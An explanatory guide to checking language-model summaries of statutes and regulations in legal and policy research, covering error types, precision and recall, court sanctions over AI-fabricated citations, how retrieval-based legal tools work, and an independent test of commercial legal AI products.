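# Checking language-model summaries of statutes and regulations in legal and policy research

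## What can be wrong in a model's summary of a law

Lawyers, legislative staff and policy analysts now use language models to find and summarise statutes and regulations and to compare them across jurisdictions. Legal codes are enormous, and a model can work through in minutes what would take a person weeks. But some of the summaries are wrong, and a wrong one usually looks just like a right one. The way to check a summary depends on the kinds of errors it might contain.

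A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of writing to predict the next word, then train further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. When a user asks for a summary of a statute, the model builds the answer piece by piece from what is probable given the question and the words so far. This procedure does not by itself check the summary against the statute. Many legal tools therefore add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first fetches passages from a collection and the model then answers from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, liken the difference to that between a closed-book and an open-book exam. Retrieval helps, but the system can still fetch the wrong passage or the model can misreport the right one.

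The fluency of a summary is a poor guide to its accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and the standard tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer scores nothing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training on their ratings can push a model towards sounding sure. A person who hasn't read a statute tends to write vaguely about it, which gives readers some warning, but a model's prose lacks that cue. Verma (2026) warns in *Is this Citation on Point?* that smooth legal text encourages people to rely on it even where its claims have no support.

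### Why statutes and regulations resist summary

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts, and a regulation is a rule that a government agency issues under a power given by a statute. In the United States the two are in separate collections, and a correct answer often needs both. For example, § 421.11 of the *Michigan Employment Security Act*, the state's unemployment insurance law, opens certain records to "interested parties", but the Michigan Administrative Code defines that term, at R 421.201, and a federal regulation, 20 CFR 603.2, defines "public official". Sometimes the statute doesn't address the question at all. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri et al., 2026) reports that in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the operative rules on whether an unemployed person may look only for part-time work are in regulations or policy documents.

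Statutes also differ from ordinary prose in that a paragraph may be incomplete without text elsewhere, which is a problem for software that cuts text into chunks. *What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, gives the example of 22 U.S.C. § 9682(a)(1)(C), a sentence fragment about savings and costs from transferring agencies "to the Corporation". The sentence begins in a lead-in further up, which orders the President to send certain committees of Congress a reorganisation plan within 120 days of October 5, 2018. A definition elsewhere in the chapter identifies "the Corporation" as the United States International Development Finance Corporation. In the paper's comparison, a general-purpose RAG approach retrieved the neighbouring paragraphs but neither the lead-in nor the definition. Even without them, a model could write a fluent sentence from the retrieved material.

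A statute can define an exception only by citing another section. Montana lets its unemployment agency recover food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but subsection (7) of the statute forbids this in any case that meets "53-2-108(2)" (FindLaw, *Deduction and withholding of unemployment benefits to repay overissuance of food stamps*). A reader who doesn't look up that section won't know how broad the exception is.

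A model may also have learned from several versions of the same statute, because old copies and commentary remain available after the legislature changes the text. Michigan's § 421.11, for example, dates from 1936, and its published history lists 22 amendments, the last effective on July 1, 2018.

### Six questions to ask of a sentence

Any sentence in a summary that makes a claim about the law can fail at six points:

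1. Does the provision exist?
2. If the sentence quotes, is the quotation exact?
3. Does the provision support the claim?
4. Was it in force on the date that matters?
5. Do definitions, exceptions or other provisions change the result?
6. Is anything relevant missing?

Passing on one question is weak evidence that a summary will pass on the others. For example, food stamps, now officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), help poorer American households buy food. A household that receives more than it was entitled to must repay the excess, called an "overissuance", and some states deduct the debt from unemployment benefit. Afane and colleagues tested several systems on a benchmark of unemployment-insurance questions. The most accurate was STARA, a statutory research system built by Surani and colleagues, but it wrongly reported that Mich. Comp. Laws § 421.11 lets Michigan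 deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefit.

Section 421.11 exists, and anyone can find it on the legislature's website. It is in the right statute, the one that governs unemployment benefit.

A summary can misquote the law, but this sentence contains no quotation to check. If the tool had put "may deduct and withhold" in quotation marks and attributed the words to § 421.11, a text search would have exposed the error, because the word "deduct" does not appear in that section.

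The provision does not support the claim. Subsection (b)(2) requires the unemployment agency to give certain other agencies information about a named person: wages, employer, benefits received, home address, and any refusal of work. The recipients include the U.S. Department of Agriculture and the state and local agencies that run food stamps. They may obtain the data to decide eligibility, set the amount of benefit, or investigate fraud, and they must sign an agreement and pay the cost of supplying it. The section therefore authorises sharing information with the food-stamp authorities, but gives no power to take money on their behalf.

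A hurried reader could miss this, because subsection (f) does concern debts. It allows the Michigan agency to collect money from a claimant who must repay benefits to another state or a foreign government, but these are unemployment benefits, paid under that jurisdiction's employment security law. Afane and colleagues found the same confusion when they put the question to Westlaw's commercial survey tool. Some of its 20 false positives treated arrangements between states about unemployment benefits as authority to collect food-stamp debts.

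Whether the provision was in force depends on the date the analyst cares about. The Michigan Legislature's copy of July 7, 2025 is complete through Public Act 5 of that year, which is good enough for a question about that July. An analyst writing a later memo needs a later copy. The current text is wrong for a dispute over a benefit week in 2017 because the 2018 amendment came afterwards.

Several other provisions bear on the result. Section 421.30 of the *Michigan Employment Security Act* makes rights to benefits "absolutely inalienable" by assignment, garnishment or otherwise, except for remedies to collect debts for necessaries supplied to the recipient or dependants during unemployment. Anyone reading an implied power of deduction into the data-sharing rules would have to reconcile it with that section or argue that a food-stamp debt comes within the exception. The wording alone doesn't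 settle whether it does.

Federal law allows states to deduct food-stamp overissuances from unemployment benefits, which probably explains why the false claim sounds so reasonable. Section 303 of the Social Security Act, in the Social Security Administration's *Provisions of State Laws*, provides that a state unemployment agency "may deduct and withhold" these overissuances. For child support, the same section uses "shall", a difference that a summary tends to lose. The federal food-stamp statute, 7 U.S.C. § 2022, which OpenJurist reproduces, also lists withholding from unemployment compensation among the ways to collect an overissuance. But this federal permission is not the Michigan authority that the sentence cites.

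A summary can omit something relevant. This sentence leaves out the data-sharing duty, which is how § 421.11 relates to food stamps. More importantly, the analyst asked about Michigan, and showing that one section doesn't grant the power doesn't prove that the state lacks it, since another section or rule might grant it. Checking this requires a search that includes older terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* explains that the governing federal law used to be called the Food Stamp Act of 1977, and Michigan's section still uses the old name, so a search for "SNAP" would miss it.

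The U.S. Department of Labor's own compilation of state unemployment laws does not list a deduction power for Michigan, and Afane and colleagues left that entry unchanged when they checked STARA's apparent errors by hand. This is decent evidence that Michigan has no such power, but it isn't conclusive, because they also found that the compilation had missed nine Michigan provisions on other questions and a power to deduct food-stamp debts in West Virginia.

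### Names for the errors, and ways to count them

*Fabrication* means citing an authority or a quotation that does not exist. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written legal research reports in China, describes a report that relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation". The title looks official, but the researchers found no matching law or regulation when they checked. *Misrepresentation* means citing a real authority for something it does not support. The Michigan claim is a clear example. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) divides citation errors further, into five types.

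*Hallucination* is the wider term, covering any statement by a model that is false or that its cited source does not support. Vendors have sometimes used it more narrowly. Magesh and colleagues point out that LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents, and by that standard the Michigan sentence would be hallucination-free. They consider a real source that does not support the claim potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because the error is subtler. To catch it, a user has to open the source, understand it, weigh its authority and compare it with the claim.

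Three measures describe how well a checker finds such errors. Suppose a summary contains 100 citations, of which 10 are bad and 90 are sound. A checker flags 12 citations, 8 of them bad and 4 sound.

- *Recall* is the share of the errors that the checker finds: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- *Precision* is the share of the flags that are right: 8 out of 12, or about 67%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of sound citations that the checker wrongly flags: 4 out of 90, or about 4.4%.

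Precision and the false positive rate both concern false alarms, but precision falls when errors become rare, even if the false positive rate stays the same. If the same checker reviews 1,000 citations, 10 of them bad, at the same recall and false positive rate, it finds 8 bad citations and wrongly flags 44 of the 990 sound ones. Precision drops to 8 out of 52, about 15%, although the checker is no worse than before. Someone has to review 52 flags to find 8 errors, and the checker still misses 2 bad citations.

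Recall and precision also apply to tools that search for law. For such a tool, recall is the share of the relevant provisions that it finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. Neither figure is very informative alone. Afane and colleagues calculate that answering "yes" to every question in their benchmark would score 100% on recall and 50% on precision.

### What a database lookup can settle

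Researchers can check whether a provision exists by looking it up in the official code. An exact quotation is nearly as easy to check, since software can search the official text for the same words, but a match won't show whether the quotation stops just before an exception. Checking whether the law was in force is also mostly a matter of looking it up, provided the database keeps dated versions. Li and colleagues automate part of this with a system that gives a citation full marks for existence only if the law and the article are both found in a database and the law is in effect. The citation gets half marks if the law has expired or is still pending, and none if the law or article can't be found.

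Status labels usually apply to a whole law or section, so they can miss a sentence that no longer applies within a section that is still in force. Michigan's § 421.27, for example, still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 1, 2000, and Afane and colleagues found that STARA presented it as the state's method.

Answering the other three questions requires reading the text. No database field records, for example, whether a section about sharing data supports a claim about deducting money. Software can list the definitions and cross-references relevant to a provision and search for provisions that a summary left out, but a person or another model has to judge how these affect the claim.

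Even for experts, judging whether a summary is faithful to a law is less certain than checking that the law exists. When Li and colleagues had two legal experts independently label the same citations to Chinese laws, the two agreed in all 257 cases on whether the law existed, in about 80% of 137 cases on whether the report described it faithfully, and in 88% of 204 cases on whether it supported the particular claim. A summary can also be faithful to a statute's text and still mislead about how a state applies it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Nonmonetary Eligibility*, a guide to state unemployment rules, cautions that two states may have identical laws and interpret them quite differently.

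## The view that a person must read every cited authority

Courts and professional bodies say that the person who signs a document should judge whether its summaries are faithful to the law. The signer vouches for the authorities cited in the document and so should read each one, whether the draft came from a language model, a trainee or an internet search.

This position has several strengths. It doesn't require an estimate of how often a particular model errs, and such estimates go out of date within months. It applies equally to a free chatbot and an expensive legal product. The check is also independent of the tool that made the mistake, which it wouldn't be if the lawyer asked the same model whether its citations were real. If something does go wrong, a named person has to answer for it. Supporters can also argue that in nearly every case where a court has punished a lawyer over AI-generated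 errors, anyone who tried to read the cited source would have found the problem. This is mostly true, though partly because of which errors courts get to see.

### What the rules require

In American federal courts, this duty predates language models. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions have a proper basis. The test is objective, so a lawyer who honestly believed a false citation was correct can still break the rule. Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, quoting an Oklahoma decision, wrote in *Sanctions Order* (2026) that the duty "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel".

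The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states adapt, stated its position in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. According to Vaquill's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* (2026), a guide from a legal software vendor, the opinion warns that a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an "appropriate degree" of independent verification could breach the duty of competence. That wording allows for less than a full check, and the opinion gives the example of a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and so need not reread every contract it summarises. Although the example concerns contracts rather than the law, it shows that the ABA's position is less strict than a rule that lawyers must read everything.

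The English High Court was firmer in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. It held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. Those sources include the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty covers advice to clients as well as court papers, and it applies even when a lawyer relies on somebody else's AI research. The court did not think that careful prompting, such as telling the tool not to answer if it is unsure, would materially help, although a tax tribunal had suggested that it would reduce the danger.

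Florida has the newest of these rules. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and an amendment issued the same day apply to everyone who signs a court filing from June 15, 2026, with or without a lawyer. By signing, they represent that the legal authorities in the filing "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The court also stopped local courts from imposing their own AI rules, such as the Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Filers of Court Documents* (2026), which required filers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they had personally reviewed the document and verified its accuracy.

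This change is bigger than it looks, because the local order was about the process and the new promise is about the result. The new promise also lacks the phrase "to the best of the signer's knowledge", which qualifies the neighbouring promise that the filing has good grounds. A signer can therefore keep the new promise without opening a case, if the citation happens to be correct, and arguably breaks it by misciting a case they read carefully. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case that the filing describes wrongly. The promise covers only the authorities that the filing identifies, not those it omits. English solicitors have a separate duty to tell the court about relevant cases and statutes, but only those they are aware of.

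The rules are consistent about who is responsible for an error, but less so about who has to do the reading. The strictest version comes from the California Court of Appeal in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), which said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit seems to allow a little more. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), it faulted a lawyer for leaving the supervision of AI-generated work to "staff" when the lawyer or another attorney should have supervised it, which suggests that a colleague could have done so. The High Court compared the duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work, and lawyers do rely on trainees. The director of a research team who signs a long memo would have to read every authority in it under the California version, but under the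 others would have to make sure that a competent person had read them, and would take the blame if nobody had.

Most policy research never reaches a court, and none of these rules binds an analyst who isn't a lawyer. But invented references have also turned up in government and consultancy reports.

### What the lawyers filed, and what they skipped

*Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous in June 2023. According to the High Court of Justice's account, neither the opposing lawyer nor the New York court could find seven of the cases that a lawyer had taken from ChatGPT and cited. When the judge ordered the lawyer to produce them, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them instead of looking in a legal database, and then filed the results. The judge described the legal analysis in them as "gibberish" and imposed a $5,000 penalty. A lawyer could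 perhaps still plead ignorance of the risk in 2023, but a federal appeals court held in 2026 that this is no longer an excuse.

In *Noland*, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer wrote a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and ran the result through other AI tools to check for errors, but did not read the final version before filing it. The court imposed a $10,000 penalty. It refused to award the other side its legal costs, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't noticed the false quotations either.

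*Farris* is the most useful of these cases for anyone who thinks a professional product removes the need to check. The court-appointed defense lawyer filed a brief under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI platform of Westlaw, one of the two big American legal research services. A staff member had uploaded trial court documents to generate a first draft, and the lawyer then spent six hours working on it in the same file.

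Every authority in the brief was real, so checking that each one existed would have revealed no problems. But three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them, and the brief misdescribed two decisions about longer sentences for people who lead a crime. It said the court had reversed the increase in one case, when the court had upheld it. It quoted the other decision as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded being a supervisor. The lawyer spent six hours editing the draft without catching these errors, presumably because he or she was improving it and not comparing it with the sources. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit refused to pay for the work, removed the lawyer from the case and sent the opinion to the officials responsible for discipline. The client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

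In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a woman sued her two brothers for control of a family winery and $12 million. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), her side's three briefs, filed over five months, contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. The ABA Journal reports that her lawyer was from San Diego and had no Oregon licence, so a Portland lawyer also served in the case. *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties*, by the law firm GR LLP, adds that the client had allegedly prepared the briefs herself. If so, two lawyers could have checked her drafts before the judge saw them, but apparently neither looked up the cases.

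The judge dismissed her claims permanently in December 2025 and fined the San Diego lawyer $15,500. The Portland lawyer's failure was not taking part. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that the judge made that lawyer pay 15% of the brothers' $94,704.38 in costs and fees, or about $14,200. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) puts the two lawyers' combined bill at $110,204.38 and noted in October 2026 that the case was still ongoing.

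*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute between a lawyer and a city over legal fees, is more unusual because both sides cited invented cases. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cases cited in three filings, four of them from the city's lawyers and two from the lawyers for Withers. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), she told all four lawyers to appear and explain why she should not punish them, and to bring two copies of each case. They admitted that the cases came from unverified AI use. One of the invented decisions had the initials "SA" in its docket number, as *Withers* does, which suggests that the model had attributed the decision to Aycock.

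On each side, an out-of-state lawyer used AI to produce the filing and verified nothing, and a local lawyer's electronic signature went on it although that lawyer hadn't reviewed it. All four lawyers first learned of the false citations from the judge's order, so neither side had noticed the other's. Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Aycock removed all four from the case and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years.

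The later court in *Ayinde* rejected a common defence among people who get caught, that a false citation does no harm if the legal point is right. The barrister had cited five cases that don't exist, and her side compared this to putting the wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. The court held that the comparison "entirely misses the point". In an earlier ruling in that case, the High Court of Justice's *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the judge thought that one of her arguments was good and asked, "Why put a fake case in?" Berman (2026), in *Is it OK if "Actual Authorities" Support the "Bogus" Proposition Set Out*, reads *Withers* as also rejecting this defence.

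The excuse that a statement is true despite its bad citation is weak in court, because opponents and judges waste time looking for the case. It is a bit stronger for a policy memo, but the reader still can't know the statement is true without redoing the research, which a citation is meant to spare them.

### When the false authority is a statute

Most of the well-known examples involve invented cases, but lawyers have got into the same trouble with legislation. In *Ayinde*, the barrister, acting for a homeless man, pleaded that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 obliged the council to house him while it reviewed its decision. The subsection says that the authority "may" do so, as anyone who read it would have seen. The judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each for the invented cases and the misstated statute together. It is not certain that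 she used AI. She denied it, and the later court thought she had either used it or deliberately included false citations.

When the council's solicitor pointed out the mistake, the law centre sent a reply, which the barrister had drafted, arguing that the discretion was not as broad as the word "may" suggested. The lawyers kept their reading even with the text in front of them, which is a problem for the view that reading settles things. Checking only that a citation number led to a judgment would also have missed one of the pleading's invented cases, because its number belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates.

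The out-of-state lawyer for Withers is a second example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi noted that a bankruptcy court in Louisiana sanctioned her in April 2026 for two filings that contained "nonexistent cases and statutes". *Farris* is nearly a third example. One of the invented quotations in that case was attributed to the official commentary on the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which a government commission writes.

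Still, statutes seem to be a small part of the record. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. Of 50 consecutive entries from January 2026, only three involve a "legal norm", his category for legal authority other than case law. Two of those were fabrications and one was a misrepresentation. Briefs may cite more cases than statutes, or judges may look up the cases first. False statements about statutes may also be harder to notice. For example, a judge who only looked up the section number might miss the error in the Michigan sentence about food-stamp debts.

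### Counting the cases

Charlotin's count includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated false material, and some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The total was 160 in July 2025, according to a French headline, and 979 by early 2026. It is presumably much higher now. The count covers many countries, and one lawsuit can appear more than once.

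Most of these people are not lawyers. Of the 50 entries from January 2026, which cover two weeks, 30 involve people representing themselves, 18 involve lawyers, one involves a prosecutor and one involves an Indian judge. The split was similar a few months earlier. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court*, Pfefferkorn downloaded the American cases up to October 7, 2025 and found that 160 involved self-represented litigants and 114 involved lawyers or their staff.

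Pfefferkorn, who works at Stanford, then looked up the 129 firms and government offices behind those 114 cases. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, so about 90% were small. Two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases. Eighteen of those involved some version of ChatGPT, but six involved Westlaw's tools and three involved those of its main rival, LexisNexis.

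The figures can't show that small firms are more careless unless we also know what share of all AI-assisted filings comes from small firms. Large firms may also have people who catch errors before filing, in which case their models could be making just as many mistakes. Pfefferkorn's explanation is that overworked lawyers with little support find the tools very tempting. The law centre in *Ayinde*, a charity with few staff and many cases, fits that description. It had never made a practice of checking the citations that barristers gave it.

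### Do sanctions deter?

Judges have been getting tougher on invented citations. When three lawyers from a large firm, Butler Snow, filed five of them in Alabama, the judge said that the offence called for more than "reprimands and modest fines" and removed the lawyers from the case, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports. Despite these penalties, the number of cases has risen. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* says the court is receiving more and more such filings.

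Nothing seems to deter some people. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes plaintiffs whose papers cited cases that don't exist. Less than 12 hours after receiving an order from the court, they filed a declaration citing at least four more. The lawyer in *Withers* made her Louisiana filings in March 2026, two months after appearing before Judge Aycock to explain the first set. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers implicated in more than one case, including one implicated in four within 30 days.

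These stories show that a warning doesn't work on everybody. They provide little evidence about the lawyers who read the news, got worried and started checking, because those lawyers never appear in a database of failures.

The rising total doesn't settle the matter either, because AI use and detection have been rising too. Suppose that lawyers in some state make 10,000 AI-assisted filings a month, 1% of them contain a false authority, and courts catch a fifth of those, which gives 20 cases. Later there are 40,000 such filings a month, 0.5% contain a false authority, and courts catch two fifths of those, which gives 80 cases. The count has quadrupled although the lawyers' error rate has halved. These numbers are made up, but the direction of the changes is plausible. Detection, for example, has improved. Charlotin has built an automated citation checker, and in one Kansas case it found at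 least two invented citations in a brief that the court had not examined for them.

The total is also a poor measure of deterrence among lawyers because most of the people counted have no law licence to lose. The consequences are mild for most offenders, although the dismissals and six-figure bills make the news. Of the 50 entries from January 2026, 18 record a warning, sometimes along with another measure, and only two list a sum of money ($7,000 and $500).

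A lack of fear of the penalty may not be why lawyers fail to check citations. In the ABA's 2024 technology survey, as Vaquill summarises it, 30% of respondents reported using AI, and accuracy was the most common concern, at 75%. The High Court of Justice listed several published warnings from English professional bodies and concluded that guidance alone was not enough. Lawyers who file false citations usually don't know the citations are false, so a penalty can work only by changing their habits beforehand. There is a little evidence that a penalty can change the habits of those who receive it. The law centre's chief executive has since told all his colleagues to check every citation that a barrister gives them.

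This evidence can't show whether sanctions deter lawyers in general. A proper test would take random samples of filings from before and after a well-publicised penalty, check every citation in them, and compare the change with that in a similar district that had no such penalty. The databases can't replace this test because they record filings found to have bad citations, but not the total number of filings.

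### Errors that someone noticed

The numerator is also incomplete, because somebody has to notice a false citation before a judge can write about it, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others. Of the 50 entries from January 2026, 47 involve at least one invented authority, which a failed search exposes. Sixteen involve a misrepresented source, and only two involve overturned law.

The results are different when somebody checks every citation. In the second of the two cases that the High Court decided with *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a bank. A judicial assistant checked all 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the others were real but did not contain the words quoted from them, or did not support the point. One of the nonexistent decisions was attributed to the judge dealing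 with the application.

In *Withers*, after the judge's order, the local lawyer on one side had every citation in that side's filings checked. The resulting chart showed misrepresentations of the law and a fake quotation in papers that the judge had not listed. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found over two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations, and called this a conservative estimate because it had counted only the clear ones.

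The claim that reading the source would have caught nearly every sanctioned error holds up well for the cases here. A reader who checked would not find the invented cases or quotations, and would see that section 188(3) uses the word "may". But judges punish errors that are plain once someone looks, so a list of punished errors will always make reading look close to perfect. If a summary describes a section correctly but misses an exception in a different act, the mistake looks like an ordinary disagreement about the law, and a court is unlikely to sanction anyone for it.

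Reading the cited authorities also can't reveal one that the summary left out. An analyst who read every statute cited in a survey of the part-time work rules would still miss Utah's rule, because it isn't in a statute.

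## The view that tools should answer only from the legal text

Legal publishers and other makers of legal AI tools want to prevent errors so that readers have fewer to catch. A general chatbot can invent authorities because its answers aren't tied to an actual text. A tool that answers only from retrieved statutes and cases should invent far fewer, and if it links each statement to a source, the reader can open that source with one click. Some vendors have made stronger claims. Magesh and colleagues quote a Thomson Reuters executive who said in 2024 that retrieval in Westlaw's AI tool reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", and a LexisNexis promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

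In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), who runs product management for Westlaw, makes a more careful case. Dahn accepts that the tools make mistakes and describes three kinds. An answer can be right but cite the wrong source, which a reader discovers by opening the source. It can be right except for a stray false statement, which usually contradicts the rest of the answer. Or it can be entirely wrong, which Dahn calls rare but more dangerous. Treatises are also sometimes well written, convincing and wrong, and nobody tells researchers to avoid them.

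Dahn adds that even if only 1% of answers contained errors, people would still have to check every answer. So the publishers agree with the courts that somebody must read the law. They claim the reading goes faster when a tool has already found the right sources and made fewer mistakes.

### From a question to a linked answer

Suppose section 14 of a state's housing code lets "the tenant of a dwelling" withhold rent if the heating fails, and section 2 defines "dwelling" to exclude mobile homes. If a user asks whether the tenant of a mobile home can withhold rent over a broken heater, the answer under section 14 is no.

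The developer splits the code into chunks before anyone asks a question. The chunks are often a section or a few paragraphs long, because short passages are easier to search. Sections 2 and 14 end up in different chunks. Section 14 doesn't indicate that "dwelling" has a special meaning, so its chunk looks complete.

Next, the software indexes the chunks. For keyword search, it records which words appear in each chunk. For semantic search, a separate model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A passage can have a similar embedding without being relevant. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case written by a different judge. They think the match came from the plaintiff's name and the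 word "judge", which appears nine times in the short order.

When the system receives the question, it searches the index. A keyword search for "mobile home" would find section 2, along with every rule on licensing mobile-home parks. A semantic search would find section 14, and probably also a related section on when a landlord may withhold a deposit, which doesn't answer the question. Many systems combine the two methods. Semantic search can also confuse terms that lawyers distinguish. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about the unrelated concept of "moral turpitude".

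Sometimes the system searches for the wrong issue. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was about negligence, so finding the right sources required some legal analysis first.

The system then ranks the results and passes only the top few to the model. A ranking based on similar wording doesn't reflect whether a passage binds the court in question or is still good law, although developers can add filters for place and date. In the housing example, section 14 ranks first. Section 2 ranks too low to reach the model because only one of its forty definitions mentions mobile homes.

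The model now answers that the tenant may withhold rent under section 14. The error here comes from what the model received, but a model can also misread the right passage. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised a federal sentencing statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3583, as unconstitutional, when the court had rejected that argument. Tools that use retrieval can also invent legislation. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist, apparently because it had retrieved a 1996 court decision on the subject.

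If the search finds nothing suitable, the model should decline to answer, but models often don't. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from American court opinions and asked them to pick the holding, meaning the rule that the passage cited a case for. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the right choice. Six text-generating models picked a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of these questions. Most were small, cheap models running on low reasoning settings, and larger ones may do better.

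Finally, the tool adds links. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool did this after writing the answer, and left out links to cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. Some answers repeated a proposition from an overruled case without a citation. If their explanation is right, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer removed only the citation, which would have helped a reader notice the problem.

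### The first independent test

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale registered their questions publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so they could not pick questions afterwards to suit a conclusion. They wrote or adapted 162 questions and took another 40 from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general legal research and 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. For example, one asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

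People with legal training graded every answer by hand. An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained nothing false, and grounded if its key statements cited sources that supported them. False or wrongly sourced answers counted as hallucinations. A refusal, or a correct answer without citations for its key statements, counted as incomplete. A fourth person independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

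| Product | Accurate (correct and grounded) | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4, which answered without any retrieved text, hallucinated more often than all three. This supports the publishers' basic claim that retrieval helps. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That may have led it to guess more, which would exaggerate the benefit of retrieval.

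Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column largely because it seldom gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its answers, and each Thomson Reuters product did so in roughly 45%. When the Thomson Reuters products did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

These are answer-level error rates, meaning the share of answers with at least one false or unsupported statement. A claim-level error rate, the share of individual statements that are wrong, would be lower. Longer answers have more chances to include an error, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 17% rate would imply about 26% for Westlaw. Westlaw's actual rate was 33%, so length probably explains only part of the gap.

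The researchers also looked for the causes of the hallucinations, and a single hallucinated answer could have more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, as its tool often had suitable sources but drew the wrong conclusion from them. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more.

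Many of the test's questions were about cases, so its hallucination rates may not carry over to legislation. The rates also don't include omissions, because the test graded an answer as correct if what it said was true, even when it gave only part of the law.

### What the vendors replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI draws on articles by the company's own lawyers instead of the full text of statutes and cases. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports Thomson Reuters' objection that this was the wrong product to test. The objection was fair, but the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and the company had refused. The company then granted access, and the researchers repeated the test. LawSites' *In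 Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) notes that the Westlaw tool "did not fare well".

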